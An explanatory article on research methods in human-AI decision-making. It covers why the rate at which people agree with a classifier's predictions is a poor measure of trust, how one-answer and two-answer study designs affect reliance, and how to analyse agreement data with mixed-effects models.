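# Agreement with a classifier as a measure of trust, and why it does not show that users are right

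## Trust, reliance and the reason agreement is counted

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into fixed categories, such as scans into "tumour" and "no tumour", or loan applicants into likely and unlikely to repay. Where mistakes are serious, organisations often leave the final decision to a person who sees the classifier's output. Researchers have run many experiments on how people use this output, and in many of them they treat the share of people's answers that match the classifier's predictions as a measure of trust.

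Researchers count agreement in sessions like those in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018). The study recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. A participant goes through three training examples, passes an attention check and starts on the first of 20 reviews of Chicago hotels. A line above the text gives the machine's prediction that the review is deceptive. The participant then presses "Genuine" or "Deceptive". Each answer earns five cents, plus a 40 per cent bonus if it is correct.

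If the participant presses "Deceptive", the researcher has the classifier's prediction, the participant's answer and the fact that they match. In this study the researcher also has the ground truth, the correct answer established independently of both the participant and the classifier. It is based on where each review came from. The 800 reviews from the travel site TripAdvisor count as genuine, and the 800 that paid workers wrote to order count as deceptive. In an exit survey, participants also give details such as their age group and education, and guess their own score.

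The researcher does not know what answer this participant would have given without the label. They may have already thought the review looked fake. They may have leaned towards "Genuine" but deferred to the label, had no opinion and followed it, or barely read the review. The recorded answer is the same in every case. Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, describe this as a basic ambiguity in the data, since a match may mean that the person took the advice or reached the same judgement independently.

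### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

The most cited definition of trust in this field comes from research on older automation, such as autopilots and paper mill controllers. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Uncertainty means the person cannot be sure of the outcome, and vulnerability means they could lose something if the outcome is bad. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, 2021) reviewed 83 papers reporting experiments on trust in AI and found that only 22 defined trust. Ten of those used Lee and See's definition.

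The hotel study does not fit that definition well. Participants are uncertain, since people find fake reviews very hard to spot, but a mistake costs them only a bonus of about two cents. Vereschak and colleagues argue that "confidence" is a better word than "trust" when a person has little to lose.

Reliance is whether a person observably follows or overrides a system's advice. Lee and See distinguish it from trust by placing the two at different points in a sequence. Beliefs about a system shape a person's attitude towards it, the attitude shapes what they intend to do, and the intention becomes action if circumstances allow, which they often do not. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect what people do, whatever they think of the machine. People can also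 rely on something they do not trust. In an example from Vereschak and colleagues, one patient follows a doctor's treatment without trusting it because there is no alternative, while another trusts the doctor but cannot afford the treatment.

Researchers do not fully agree on what counts as reliance. The loosest definition includes any match between a person's answer and the AI's, even a coincidental one. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses stricter assumptions, namely that the person can form their own prediction about each case and consults the AI's recommendation before deciding. These assumptions exclude someone who copies every label without thinking about the case and someone who never looks at the label. The stricter definition is closer to what most people mean by relying on advice, but applying it requires some information about the person's own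 view, which the hotel session does not provide.

Confusing trust, an attitude, with reliance, a behaviour, can make studies hard to compare. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) compares Lai and Tan's hotel study with an experiment by Cheng and colleagues on an algorithm for university admissions. Both teams tested whether explaining a system's output makes people trust it more. Lai and Tan measured trust as the percentage of predictions that participants followed, and found that explanations raised it. Cheng and colleagues used a survey scale and found no effect. The two results may be compatible, because the first team measured what people did and the second measured what people reported feeling.

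### One answer, two answers or no help

The hotel session is an example of the one-answer design, also called concurrent or one-step, in which participants see the prediction together with the case and answer once. Vereschak and colleagues found this design in 46 of the studies they reviewed, far more than any other. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of experiments in the field, likewise describes the typical set-up as one in which the model provides a prediction and the user chooses to follow or ignore it. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of conversational assistants, still describes most research on AI-assisted decisions as a single exchange in which the user accepts or overrides a prediction.

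In the two-answer design, also called sequential or two-step, participants commit themselves before they see any advice. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) gives a clear example of the procedure:

1. Participants read a profile of a person.
2. They make a yes-or-no prediction about that person and rate their confidence in it on a seven-point scale.
3. They see the AI's prediction with an explanation in ordinary language, and pick out the features it highlights, which confirms that they have read it.
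4. They predict again, changing their answer or keeping it, and rate their confidence a second time.

The researcher now has two answers from the same person on the same case, one from before the classifier's prediction was shown and one from after. If the first differs from the prediction and the second matches it, the researcher can see that the person switched.

The two answers need not be consecutive. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) had participants sort 15 tweets into offensive and not offensive by themselves. The researchers then showed them 15 "very similar" tweets with a classifier's labels. These were in fact the same tweets, so the researchers could compare each person's answers with and without the labels.

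Vereschak and colleagues counted only 14 studies in which participants decided both before and after seeing a recommendation. By contrast, most studies of *appropriate* reliance, which means following AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, collect a first answer because several of their measures cannot be computed without one. Of 22 such studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), 20 collected a first answer and only four used a one-answer design (some did both).

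A control arm is a group of participants, or a block of trials, with no help from the classifier. In Lai and Tan's control arm, workers saw only the review and the two buttons. Each arm of the study had 80 workers, enough for five answers to each of 320 reviews, so the researchers could compare how people answered the same reviews with and without the label. Because the comparison is between groups, it shows how often similar people pressed "Deceptive" without the label, but not what a particular participant who pressed it with the label would have answered alone. Tejeda and colleagues came closer to measuring individuals by having each participant alternate between blocks of images with the classifier's help and blocks without it, which gave them a record of each person's unaided ability.

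In *Thinking Twice* (2026), 130 people worked on brain teasers, some without assistance, some with ChatGPT from the start, and some with ChatGPT only after trying on their own.

### Why researchers count agreement

The agreement rate is the share of final answers that match the classifier's prediction. A participant who gives the same answer as the classifier on 15 of 20 reviews has an agreement rate of 75 per cent.

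This count goes by several names. Lai and Tan call it trust. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), a study of second opinions, uses "overall reliance" for the chance that a person's decision matches the model's prediction. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) calls it "Human-AI Agreement" and specifies that a match counts whether the recommendation is right or wrong. Cao and Huang (2022), in *Understanding User Reliance on AI in Assisted Decision-Making*, list it as the "agreement fraction" among task-based measures of trust. Because the names vary, a reader has to check the definitions to know whether two papers measured the same thing.

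The agreement rate appeals to researchers largely because they can measure it without asking people for an answer before showing the recommendation, so they can leave the task as people would meet it at work. *Does More Advice Help?* chose its measures partly for this reason, noting that in many real settings, especially where people label data with a model's help, the recommendation is there from the start and nobody has to record an independent decision. Tejeda and colleagues add that showing the recommendation immediately saves time. In Vereschak and colleagues' review, all seven papers that tested working prototypes also showed it immediately.

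Researchers also do not need the ground truth to calculate the agreement rate. They need only the prediction and the decision, and most systems that show predictions and record users' decisions will have both in their logs. The hotel study had the ground truth only because someone had commissioned 800 fake reviews. Outside the laboratory, people often learn the truth late or never. For example, a lender who turns an applicant down does not find out whether that applicant would have repaid.

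Measuring agreement also removes the need for a questionnaire. Participants usually fill in a trust scale at the end of a session, which gives one score per person. The scale that Papenmeier and colleagues used has 19 items, too many to answer after every tweet. Agreement can be recorded for every decision, so a researcher can calculate it separately for easy and hard cases, or for the first ten cases and the last ten, and see whether people's behaviour changes.

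The last advantage of counting agreement is that it records what people do. Questionnaires record what people say about their attitudes, but as Scharowski and colleagues point out, people may say they trust a system and then act as if they don't. Whether an applicant gets a loan depends on the loan officer's decision, not on how the officer later rates the software. Behaviour is therefore the right thing to observe when studying the consequences of introducing a classifier, but the difficulty is in what researchers infer from it.

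### Three questions behind one number

Researchers use the agreement rate to judge whether the classifier influenced its users, whether they trust it, and whether their decisions are better. The same rate can occur whether the answer to any of these questions is yes or no, so each needs its own evidence.

A classifier influences people to the extent that their answers differ from those they would have given without seeing its predictions. The agreement rate uses only the answers people gave with the predictions in view. A competent user and a competent classifier will agree on most cases even if the user never sees the predictions. To find out how much of the agreement the classifier caused, a researcher also needs answers given without the predictions, either from the same people beforehand or from a control group.

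Trust is an attitude, so it has to be studied through a well-tested questionnaire or an interview, and in a task where participants have something to lose. A high agreement rate is equally consistent with a user who trusts the classifier and with one who is tired, or who has no idea of the answer and nothing else to go on. Papenmeier and colleagues measured both attitude and behaviour in experiments and found that they did not match. Vereschak and colleagues therefore recommend calling agreement and similar counts "trust-related behavioral measures", which leaves open whether trust produced the behaviour.

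The agreement rate does not take the ground truth into account, so it cannot show whether users make better decisions. Following a wrong label raises the rate exactly as much as following a right one. *Does More Advice Help?* notes that its measure of overall reliance does not distinguish desirable reliance from undesirable. Raees and Papangelis make the same criticism of agreement and of counts of how often people switch to the AI's answer. To show that decisions are better, researchers need to score users' final answers against the ground truth and compare the result with users' unaided accuracy on the same or comparable cases. If users get 80 per cent of cases right with the classifier's help, that is an improvement only if they would have got fewer right alone.

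## Deciding whether to ask users for a first answer

Researchers designing a study of this kind first need to decide whether users will answer on their own before seeing the prediction. Users cannot give an independent answer once they have seen it. But asking for a first answer lengthens the task and may not resemble the way people would use the classifier at work. Experiments comparing the two designs also suggest that asking for a first answer can change how often people follow the prediction.

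### What a first answer makes visible

If users give a first answer, researchers can calculate three measures. Unaided accuracy is the share of cases users get right by themselves. The match rate is the share of cases where the user's first answer equals the classifier's prediction. The switch rate is the share of the remaining cases where the user changes to the classifier's prediction.

Suppose two users each finish with the classifier's answer on 16 of 20 cases. The first user matched the classifier on all 16 before seeing its predictions and kept their own answer on the other four, so their match rate is 80 per cent and their switch rate is zero. The second user matched it on 12 cases and switched on four of the other eight, so their match rate is 60 per cent and their switch rate is 50 per cent. Both have an agreement rate of 80 per cent, although only the second changed any answers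 after seeing the predictions.

Real users can come very close to the first pattern. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), eight veterinary radiologists recorded which of 33 findings they could see in each of 40 dog X-rays, then saw an AI tool's findings and could revise their own. Their final answers matched the tool's on 89 per cent of findings, but they had changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, so revisions account for less than one percentage point of that agreement. Most findings are absent from most X-rays, and the radiologists and the tool usually both marked them absent.

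### A model study: predicting second dates

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested whether people follow a model more when they are told it is more accurate. For each of 40 real speed dates, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk read about one dater's background, what the dater valued in a partner and how the dater had rated the other person. They predicted whether the dater wanted a second date, saw the model's yes-or-no prediction, and could then revise their own. The daters had recorded at the time whether they wanted a second date, so the researchers knew the correct answers.

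The researchers' two behavioural measures were the agreement rate (their "agreement fraction") and the switch rate (their "switch fraction"). Participants also rated their trust in the model from one to ten at the end.

In the first experiment, 1,994 people saw the same dates and the same predictions. Some heard nothing about the model's accuracy, and the rest heard that it was 60, 70, 90 or 95 per cent. Those who heard 90 or 95 per cent followed the model more often than the others. Halfway through, everyone learned their own score and the model's, which was 80 per cent. The stated figure still affected behaviour after that, but much less. In a later experiment with 1,042 people, the researchers varied the accuracy that people observed in the first half. This changed how often people followed the model in the second half, whatever figure they had heard at the start.

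These effects were clearer in the switch rate than in the agreement rate. In the first half of the first experiment, stated accuracy explained about 6 per cent of the variation in switch rates and under 4 per cent of the variation in agreement rates. In pairwise comparisons of the groups after the feedback, Yin and colleagues found five significant differences in switch rates and none in agreement rates. This is probably because the agreement rate includes every case where the person already agreed with the model, and a higher stated accuracy can change almost nothing in those cases. A researcher who had collected only final answers could have concluded that stated accuracy no longer mattered.

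However, all the participants gave a first answer, so the study shows how stated accuracy affects people who have already committed to an answer. It cannot show whether committing to one made them easier or harder to influence.

### Time, realism and anchoring

Asking for a first answer usually adds little time. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) found that a session of 15 decisions and a questionnaire took 16.4 minutes on average with first answers and 13.8 minutes without them. The veterinary radiologists took about 190 seconds per image in both designs, but those who had to answer first rated the tool's help with speed at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2 in the one-answer group. The ophthalmologists interviewed for *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023) recognised the danger of relying too heavily on an AI system's suggestion but worried that countermeasures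 would lengthen their procedures. Professionals may therefore resist a first-answer step even where it adds little time.

Asking for a first answer makes a study less realistic if users at work will see the prediction from the start, and the results may not carry over. Spillner and colleagues tested one-answer and two-answer designs, each with and without explanations of the system's predictions. Among people who saw explanations, reported trust was higher with two answers than with one (3.34 against 3.09 on a five-point scale). Among people who saw none, it was slightly lower (3.20 against 3.25). A team that tested explanations only in a two-answer study could expect a rise in trust that would not appear in a product that shows its predictions immediately.

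Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first starting point one meets. Researchers often worry that users will anchor on the classifier's prediction, and ask for a first answer partly to prevent this. But the first answer can become an anchor too. Campagner and colleagues (2026), who analysed four medical studies with 330 clinicians, call this self-anchoring and list it among the biases that affect how much influence an AI system has. The radiologists who answered first revised only about 5 per cent of the answers that differed from the tool's. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished analysis takes effort, much like returning to a task after an interruption. They also cite earlier research in which people found it hard to reverse decisions and regretted reversals more, even when reversing improved the outcome.

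A low switch rate is hard to interpret on its own. Users may have weighed the prediction and found it unconvincing, or they may have been unwilling to reconsider an answer they had already given. In the second case, the same prediction might have influenced them more if they had seen it before answering.

### Whether asking changes reliance

Spillner and colleagues found that delaying a recommendation increased overreliance. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) summarises the usual expectation, which is that a delay reduces overreliance but may increase underreliance.

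The researchers asked participants to imagine working in a university's student support office. Each participant saw data on 15 real second-year students, including grades, exams passed, family background and tuition debt, and decided whether each student was on track to graduate or in danger of dropping out. A simulated AI system gave a prediction for every student and was right on 11 of the 15, or 73 per cent. The researchers simulated it because real models trained on this dataset were more than 95 per cent accurate, so following them would almost always have been the right choice. In a pilot study, people without AI help had scored about 70 per cent.

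The experiment had a two-by-two design in which participants gave either one answer or two, and saw the prediction either alone or with the three features that best supported it. Of the 298 people who completed the study, 152 gave one answer and 146 gave two. Participants received a flat fee and learned their scores only at the end.

Spillner and colleagues defined overreliance as agreement with the system when it was wrong. Overreliance was higher in the two-answer groups, with a log-odds coefficient of 0.46 (p = .001) in a model that allowed for differences between participants and between cases. Asking for a first answer therefore multiplied the odds of agreeing with a wrong prediction by about 1.6. If a person in the one-answer design had a 50 per cent chance of agreeing with a particular wrong prediction, the chance in the two-answer design would be about 61 per cent. The effect did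 not depend detectably on whether people saw explanations. Agreement over all 15 cases was also slightly higher with two answers, but the difference was not quite significant (p = .06).

Participants who gave a first answer were right 67 per cent of the time before seeing the prediction, and they switched in about 35 per cent of the cases where the prediction contradicted them. The researchers suggest that people who had already put time into a case were more open to the system's prediction. A prediction that appears by itself after the user has finished may also attract more attention than one shown beside a table of grades from the start. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. It also used only four wrong predictions, the same four for everybody, so another set of students might have produced a larger or smaller effect.

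*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) is the paper most often cited for the view that asking users for a first answer reduces overreliance. In the experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that recognised the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion and explanation chose the same wrong ingredient 64 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for people given designs meant to make them think harder.

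Only one of those designs asked for a first answer. In another, people saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button, and in the third they waited 30 seconds for it. The researchers pooled the three and found no significant differences among them. Spillner and colleagues cite the study as a comparison of answering twice with answering once, but the 16-point difference comes from all three designs combined. People who waited or clicked did not record a first answer, so having a chance to think before seeing the advice could explain the result just as well as committing to an answer.

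Fogliato and colleagues compared the two designs directly. Eight radiologists answered before seeing the tool's findings and again afterwards, while 11 others saw the findings from the start and answered once. Agreement with the tool was 91 per cent in the one-answer group and 89 per cent in the two-answer group. The gap was wider for findings that the tool marked as present, at 71 against 65 per cent. On the findings with the most reliable ground truth, the two-answer group was more accurate when the tool was wrong (66 against 62 per cent) and less accurate when it was right (94 against 96 per cent). Overall accuracy hardly differed. These results suggest that first answers reduced agreement both when the tool was right and when it was wrong, but the study had only 19 participants and used a lenient threshold for significance.

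### Why the results conflict

Part of the disagreement comes from the number of answers people could choose from. Spillner's participants had two options, so when the system was wrong about a student, anyone who was also wrong agreed with it, and the researchers counted that as overreliance. Buçinca's participants chose from about ten ingredients, so they could be wrong in a different way from the AI. This happened in about a quarter of the cases where the AI was wrong, and Buçinca and colleagues counted those answers separately as human error. Because Spillner's participants were randomly assigned, coincidental agreement cannot explain the difference between the groups, but it does make "overreliance" mean different things in the two studies.

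The AI's mistakes in the meal task were also easier to catch. When the AI was wrong, it had always failed to recognise the ingredient with by far the most carbohydrate and suggested replacing a different one. A person who had already spotted the right ingredient had a concrete reason to reject the suggestion. The student data gave people no reason as clear as this, because a student with middling grades may graduate or drop out. Thinking first should help more when it gives people something to check the prediction against, although neither team tested this.

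Expertise and effort probably matter as well. The radiologists had a median of nine years' experience and had already answered 33 questions per image when they saw the tool's findings. Spillner's participants, who were mostly lay people with a single two-way choice to reconsider, switched about seven times as often when contradicted. The effect among radiologists also came mostly from findings that were not critical to the animal's health. When the tool marked a critical finding as present, the two groups of radiologists agreed with it almost equally often (67 and 65 per cent).

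Differences in stakes seem a less promising explanation, since no participant's decision had real consequences in any of the three studies. Buçinca and colleagues offered a small bonus to top performers, while Spillner and colleagues did not. But when Yin and colleagues paid some people ten cents for each correct prediction, the payment made no detectable difference to how often they followed the model. Real consequences for a patient or student might still matter, but these experiments didn't test that.

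The comparison can give different results even within one dataset, depending on how researchers count. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 86 people judged whether two photographs showed the same person, with an AI that was right 92.5 per cent of the time. In one condition, people saw its prediction immediately. In another, people answered first and saw the prediction only if it contradicted their answer, and then switched 44 per cent of the time. Kokje and colleagues found less overreliance with first answers (0.9 per cent of all decisions against 2.1 per cent) when they counted only wrong advice that people saw and accepted.

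That count leaves out people whose first answer matched the AI's wrong one, because they never saw any advice. Including them raises the first figure to 2.8 per cent of all decisions. That means people ended up agreeing with about 38 per cent of the AI's wrong predictions when they answered first and about 28 per cent when they saw the prediction immediately. On the measure Spillner and colleagues used, this experiment's result is therefore in the same direction as theirs. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

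Among these studies, Spillner and colleagues provide the clearest test of asking lay people for a first answer when they choose between two options. Fogliato and colleagues provide the most relevant test for experts, though with a very small sample. Neither study supports a general rule that first answers raise or lower reliance. Fogliato and colleagues also mention two earlier experiments with lay participants. One found a marginal gain in performance from first answers, and the other found no difference. Researchers who ask for a first answer should therefore assume that asking may affect the result in a direction that is hard to predict.

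### Choosing a design

Asking users for an answer both before and after they see the prediction is the better choice when the research question is about changes of mind, such as which users abandon a correct answer or what kind of explanation persuades people who disagree. It also suits workplaces where people already record a judgement before consulting the classifier. Researchers should report the results as describing how people respond to a prediction after committing to an answer. If the study compares two versions of a system, both groups should give first answers, though the results on explanations and trust suggest that the version that does better in this design may not do better when predictions appear immediately.

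Asking users for only one answer is better when the aim is to estimate how often people will follow a classifier, or how accurate they will be with it, in a workplace that shows the prediction immediately. Spillner and colleagues similarly suggest that one answer may suit later real-world use, though they recommend two for learning how people's intuitions complement a system's predictions. They say the final evaluation should take place in the workflow people will actually have.

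Many studies need both realistic behaviour and some knowledge of what people would have done alone. Researchers can then add a control group that sees no predictions, as Lai and Tan did with hotel reviews. They can use this group to measure average unaided accuracy and how often unaided answers match the classifier's on each case, without asking the people who see predictions for a first answer. Under further assumptions, researchers can also estimate how many people switched their answers, but not which people.

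If individual first answers are essential, researchers can collect them well before the advice appears. The participants in *Interacting with fallible AI* categorised a set of images without advice in one session and the same images with advice in another. The gap between sessions makes people less likely to defend their first answer. But they may remember the images or improve with practice, and some will answer differently the second time for no particular reason, which looks like a switch if the new answer happens to match the prediction.

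The remaining option is to ask for a first answer on a random subset of cases and show the prediction immediately on the rest. In a study with 300 people and 20 cases each, asking on four cases per person yields 1,200 first answers and leaves 80 per cent of decisions in the ordinary format. The subset has to be random because a match rate from the cases where the classifier is least confident would not apply to the others. People who know that the question may come could also start forming an opinion on every case, so the safest design puts these cases at the end of the session, without warning, and has a comparison group finish the same cases in the ordinary format. If final agreement clearly differs between the two groups, the question has changed people's behaviour, and the researcher should take the agreement rate from cases where the question was not asked.

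## Counting agreement in a one-answer study

The choice of cases can raise or lower the agreement rate regardless of what participants think of the classifier, so researchers should choose the cases and decide which ones the classifier will get wrong before anyone takes part.

### Choosing the cases and the errors

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) planned a one-answer study in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars to judge whether cars listed online were reasonably priced or overpriced. Each participant saw a car's photographs, specifications and price, along with an AI system's advice, and answered once. Some also saw explanations, or the system's separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications.

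The researchers generated all the advice in advance, and three car experts determined the correct answers without seeing it. The researchers then chose 64 listings, half reasonably priced and half overpriced, so that the advice was right for exactly three-quarters of each half. Each participant judged 16 of these listings, and the advice was wrong for a quarter of the decisions in every group.

If researchers instead gave each person 16 random cases from a classifier with 75 per cent accuracy, people would see four errors on average, but some would see two and others six. Their agreement rates would differ partly because they had different numbers of errors to notice.

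### Calculating the rate

The formula is the same for one participant, one case or the whole study:

agreement rate = answers that equal the classifier's prediction ÷ all answers

Researchers should calculate agreement both for each participant and for each case. In this invented example, three people judge the same four cases, and a 1 marks an answer that matches the classifier's prediction.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Participant's rate |
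|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| Participant B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Participant C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Case's rate | 100% | 100% | 67% | 33% | 75% overall |

The agreement rate for each participant shows how much agreement varies from person to person. The rate for each case shows that everyone agreed with the classifier on the first two cases and most people rejected its prediction on the fourth. The overall rate of 75 per cent does not show either pattern.

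In the used-car study, participants agreed with the advice in 69.5 per cent of decisions. The rate was about 65 per cent for people who saw only the advice and 74 per cent for those who also saw the separate assessments and explanations.

### Why researchers should not pool the decisions

A study the size of one of Lai and Tan's groups, with 80 people judging 20 reviews each, produces 1,600 decisions, but these may not be independent because each person makes 20 of them. If they were all independent and 75 per cent matched the prediction, the 95 per cent confidence interval would extend about 2.1 percentage points either side.

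Decisions by the same person are not independent, because some people follow nearly every prediction and others follow few. The intraclass correlation measures this dependence as the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between people. If each person makes *m* decisions and the correlation is *r*, the variance of the overall agreement rate is 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* times what it would be if the decisions were independent.

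Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues allowed for correlations between 0.1 and 0.4 when they planned the size of their study, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026). With 20 decisions per person and a correlation of 0.1, 1,600 decisions would be equivalent to about 550 independent ones, and the interval would extend 3.6 points on either side. With a correlation of 0.4, they would be equivalent to about 190, and the interval would extend 6.2 points.

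Decisions about the same case also resemble each other, since some predictions look right to almost everyone. Judd, Westfall and Kenny point out in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) that psychologists seldom allow for this, despite many warnings. Wolsiefer explains that if researchers ignore differences between cases, their conclusions extend only to new participants who see exactly the same cases. Recruiting more people does not solve this, because 10,000 people judging the same 20 reviews still provide evidence about only those 20.

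The used-car study shows how much this can matter. Participants followed wrong advice 69 per cent of the time when the system's assessments of the photographs and specifications agreed, and 54 per cent of the time when they conflicted. A test that treated all 960 decisions, 480 of each kind, as independent would give a p-value below .00001. But the decisions concerned only 16 listings, eight of each kind. When Mishra and colleagues compared the listings instead, the p-value was .086, and they described the evidence as weak.

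### Modelling single decisions

The usual solution is a mixed-effects logistic regression, which keeps every decision in the analysis but allows for differences between people and between cases. To study agreement, a researcher can write it as:

log-odds of a match = baseline + effect of the condition + participant's intercept + case's intercept

The odds of a match are the chance of agreeing divided by the chance of disagreeing, and the model uses their logarithm. The condition is whatever the researcher varied, such as whether people saw explanations. A participant's intercept measures how much more or less than average that person tends to agree, and a case's intercept measures how much more or less than average people tend to agree on that case. These intercepts are called random because the model treats the people and cases as samples from larger populations and estimates how widely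 each population varies. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) includes both kinds of intercept because repeated answers from one person or about one item are not independent.

Mishra and colleagues used this kind of model to predict whether decisions were correct. The listings' intercepts had a standard deviation of 0.929 on the log-odds scale. If people get an average listing right 65 per cent of the time, they would get a listing one standard deviation easier right 82 per cent of the time, and one standard deviation harder 42 per cent of the time. The participants' intercepts hardly varied.

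Participants with similar accuracy may still have differed in how willing they were to follow the advice. Three-quarters of the advice is right, so someone who follows right and wrong advice alike ten percentage points more often gains 7.5 points of accuracy from the right advice and loses 2.5 from the wrong advice, a net gain of only five. Researchers who study agreement should therefore estimate how much agreement itself varies between people.

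In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), 124 people classified news articles with an AI system's help. The estimated article intercepts did not vary in the model of final agreement, and leaving them out did not change the estimated effects of the conditions. However, the study had only 372 decisions about 60 articles, or about six per article, which is little evidence of how much articles differ. It is safer to plan for variation between people and between articles, and to drop one only if the data give a good reason.

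A simpler approach is to calculate one rate per participant and compare the rates. Mishra and colleagues did this for accuracy, as a check on their model, and got similar results. This method accounts for the similarity between answers from the same person, but not between answers about the same case.

### How researchers have used the measure

Lai and Tan's study of hotel reviews was an early use of agreement as a measure of trust. Their classifier classified 87 per cent of reviews correctly, while people without help got 51 per cent right, close to guessing. When the researchers showed people the prediction and shaded the ten words that most influenced it, people agreed with the prediction 78.7 per cent of the time.

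The researchers also shaded the same number of words at random. Agreement was then 73.4 per cent, lower than with the real shading but still significantly higher than with the prediction alone. By this measure, random shading increased trust. It may really have made people trust the classifier more, or it may have affected their answers in some other way.

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) later reported both agreement and switching. Their participants used 1994 census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. They practised on 20 profiles with feedback and then judged 40 more, gaining five cents for each correct final answer and losing two for each wrong one. They answered by themselves first. If their answer matched the model's prediction, it automatically became final, and if not, they chose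 between the two. Participants' own answers were right about 65 per cent of the time and the model's about 75 per cent.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy considered switching a stricter measure of trust than agreement, because it requires a person to deliberately give up their own answer. Their first experiment had 72 participants. The second added nine people who saw explanations, and compared them with people from the first who had seen either the model's confidence in each prediction or no extra information. Switch rates differed significantly among the three groups (p = .028), but agreement rates did not (p = .537). The comparison involved only 27 people, nine in each group.

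One likely reason only the switch rates differed is that seeing a high confidence score made people more willing to switch on cases that were easier for them. They had seldom disagreed with the model on those cases, so being more willing to switch could change few final answers.

Researchers still report both measures. Raees and Papangelis found that eight of the 22 studies they reviewed reported agreement and eight reported switching, although their appendix lists only seven for switching. All seven also reported agreement. *More Isn't Always Better*, a recent study in which participants made 50 predictions each, reports the agreement rate.

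These counts do not show how common agreement is as a measure across the field. Raees and Papangelis searched two databases for work published since 2018 and got 729 results. They kept only full, peer-reviewed papers on experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and they excluded studies that measured reliance only through accuracy, agreement or switching. This removed the studies most dependent on the agreement rate. The remaining eight all used two-answer designs, so the review offers little evidence about how researchers use agreement when they have nothing else to report.

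### What changes the rate when trust does not

A participant who never looks at the predictions still has an agreement rate, even though their trust in the classifier cannot affect their answers. That rate depends heavily on the cases the researcher chose.

Easy cases raise the rate of agreement. If the participant and the classifier each get 95 per cent of two-option cases right, and their errors are unrelated, they agree on 90.5 per cent of cases. If the participant gets 65 per cent right and the classifier 75 per cent, as in the income study, the same assumption gives agreement on only 57.5 per cent. How researchers select cases can change the difficulty considerably. The income model was right about 84 per cent of ordinary test cases but only 75 per cent of those in the experiment, because Zhang, Liao and Bellamy deliberately included as many low-confidence cases as high-confidence ones.

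Agreement rates also depend on the number of possible answers. A person who guesses evenly between two options matches any prediction half the time, while a person who guesses among five matches it a fifth of the time. Sivaraman and colleagues asked 228 critical care physicians to choose among 14 to 16 treatments for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Physicians chose the AI system's recommended treatment 8 per cent of the time without seeing it and 26.8 per cent when they saw it. The used-car buyers' rate was 69.5 per cent, but this does not show that they trusted their system more than twice as much as the physicians trusted theirs.

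With so many options, researchers also have to decide what counts as a match. Some physicians appeared to use the recommendation without adopting it exactly. When the recommendation was poor, 38.8 per cent of those who saw it chose a treatment one step away, such as the same amount of fluid with a different level of blood-pressure medication, compared with 25.5 per cent of those who did not see it (p = .09). Researchers who count only exact matches would record these answers as disagreement.

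An unbalanced mix of classes can also raise the agreement rate. If a classifier labels 90 per cent of scans healthy, a person who answers "healthy" every time agrees with it on 90 per cent of scans. In the used-car study, the system called half of the 64 listings reasonable, so someone who gave the same answer every time would have agreed with it on only half of them. Balancing the classes makes agreement easier to interpret but makes the task less like work in which one class is rare.

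For people who do look at the predictions, the share of errors matters as well. If *e* is the share of predictions that are wrong, then:

agreement rate = (1 − *e*) × rate of following right predictions + *e* × rate of following wrong predictions

The used-car participants followed right advice about 72 per cent of the time and wrong advice about 61 per cent. A quarter of the advice was wrong, so their overall rate of agreement was 69.5 per cent. If half had been wrong and they had followed each kind as often, the rate would have been about 67 per cent. The difference is small because these participants were poor at telling right advice from wrong. People who followed 90 per cent of right predictions and 30 per cent of wrong ones would have a rate of 75 per cent with a quarter of predictions wrong and 60 per cent with half wrong. If people learn the correct answers as they go, extra errors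 may also reduce their trust, and it becomes hard to separate that effect from the effect of having more wrong predictions to reject.

Finally, agreement can change as a session goes on. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (2023), Zhang, Tong and colleagues had 47 people read 50 short biographies and choose each person's occupation from five options, with a model's prediction shown above the text. The researchers divided the biographies into ten blocks of five, put one wrong prediction in each block and randomised the order. Later biographies were therefore no easier on average than earlier ones, and the model made no fewer mistakes on them.

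Among people who saw no explanations, the estimated agreement rate started at about 71 per cent and rose by 0.22 percentage points with each biography (p = .006), or about 11 points over the series. People also spent less time on each biography as they went on. The researchers analysed the average agreement rate at each position in the series rather than individual decisions, so their result does not account for differences between people in how fast their agreement rose.

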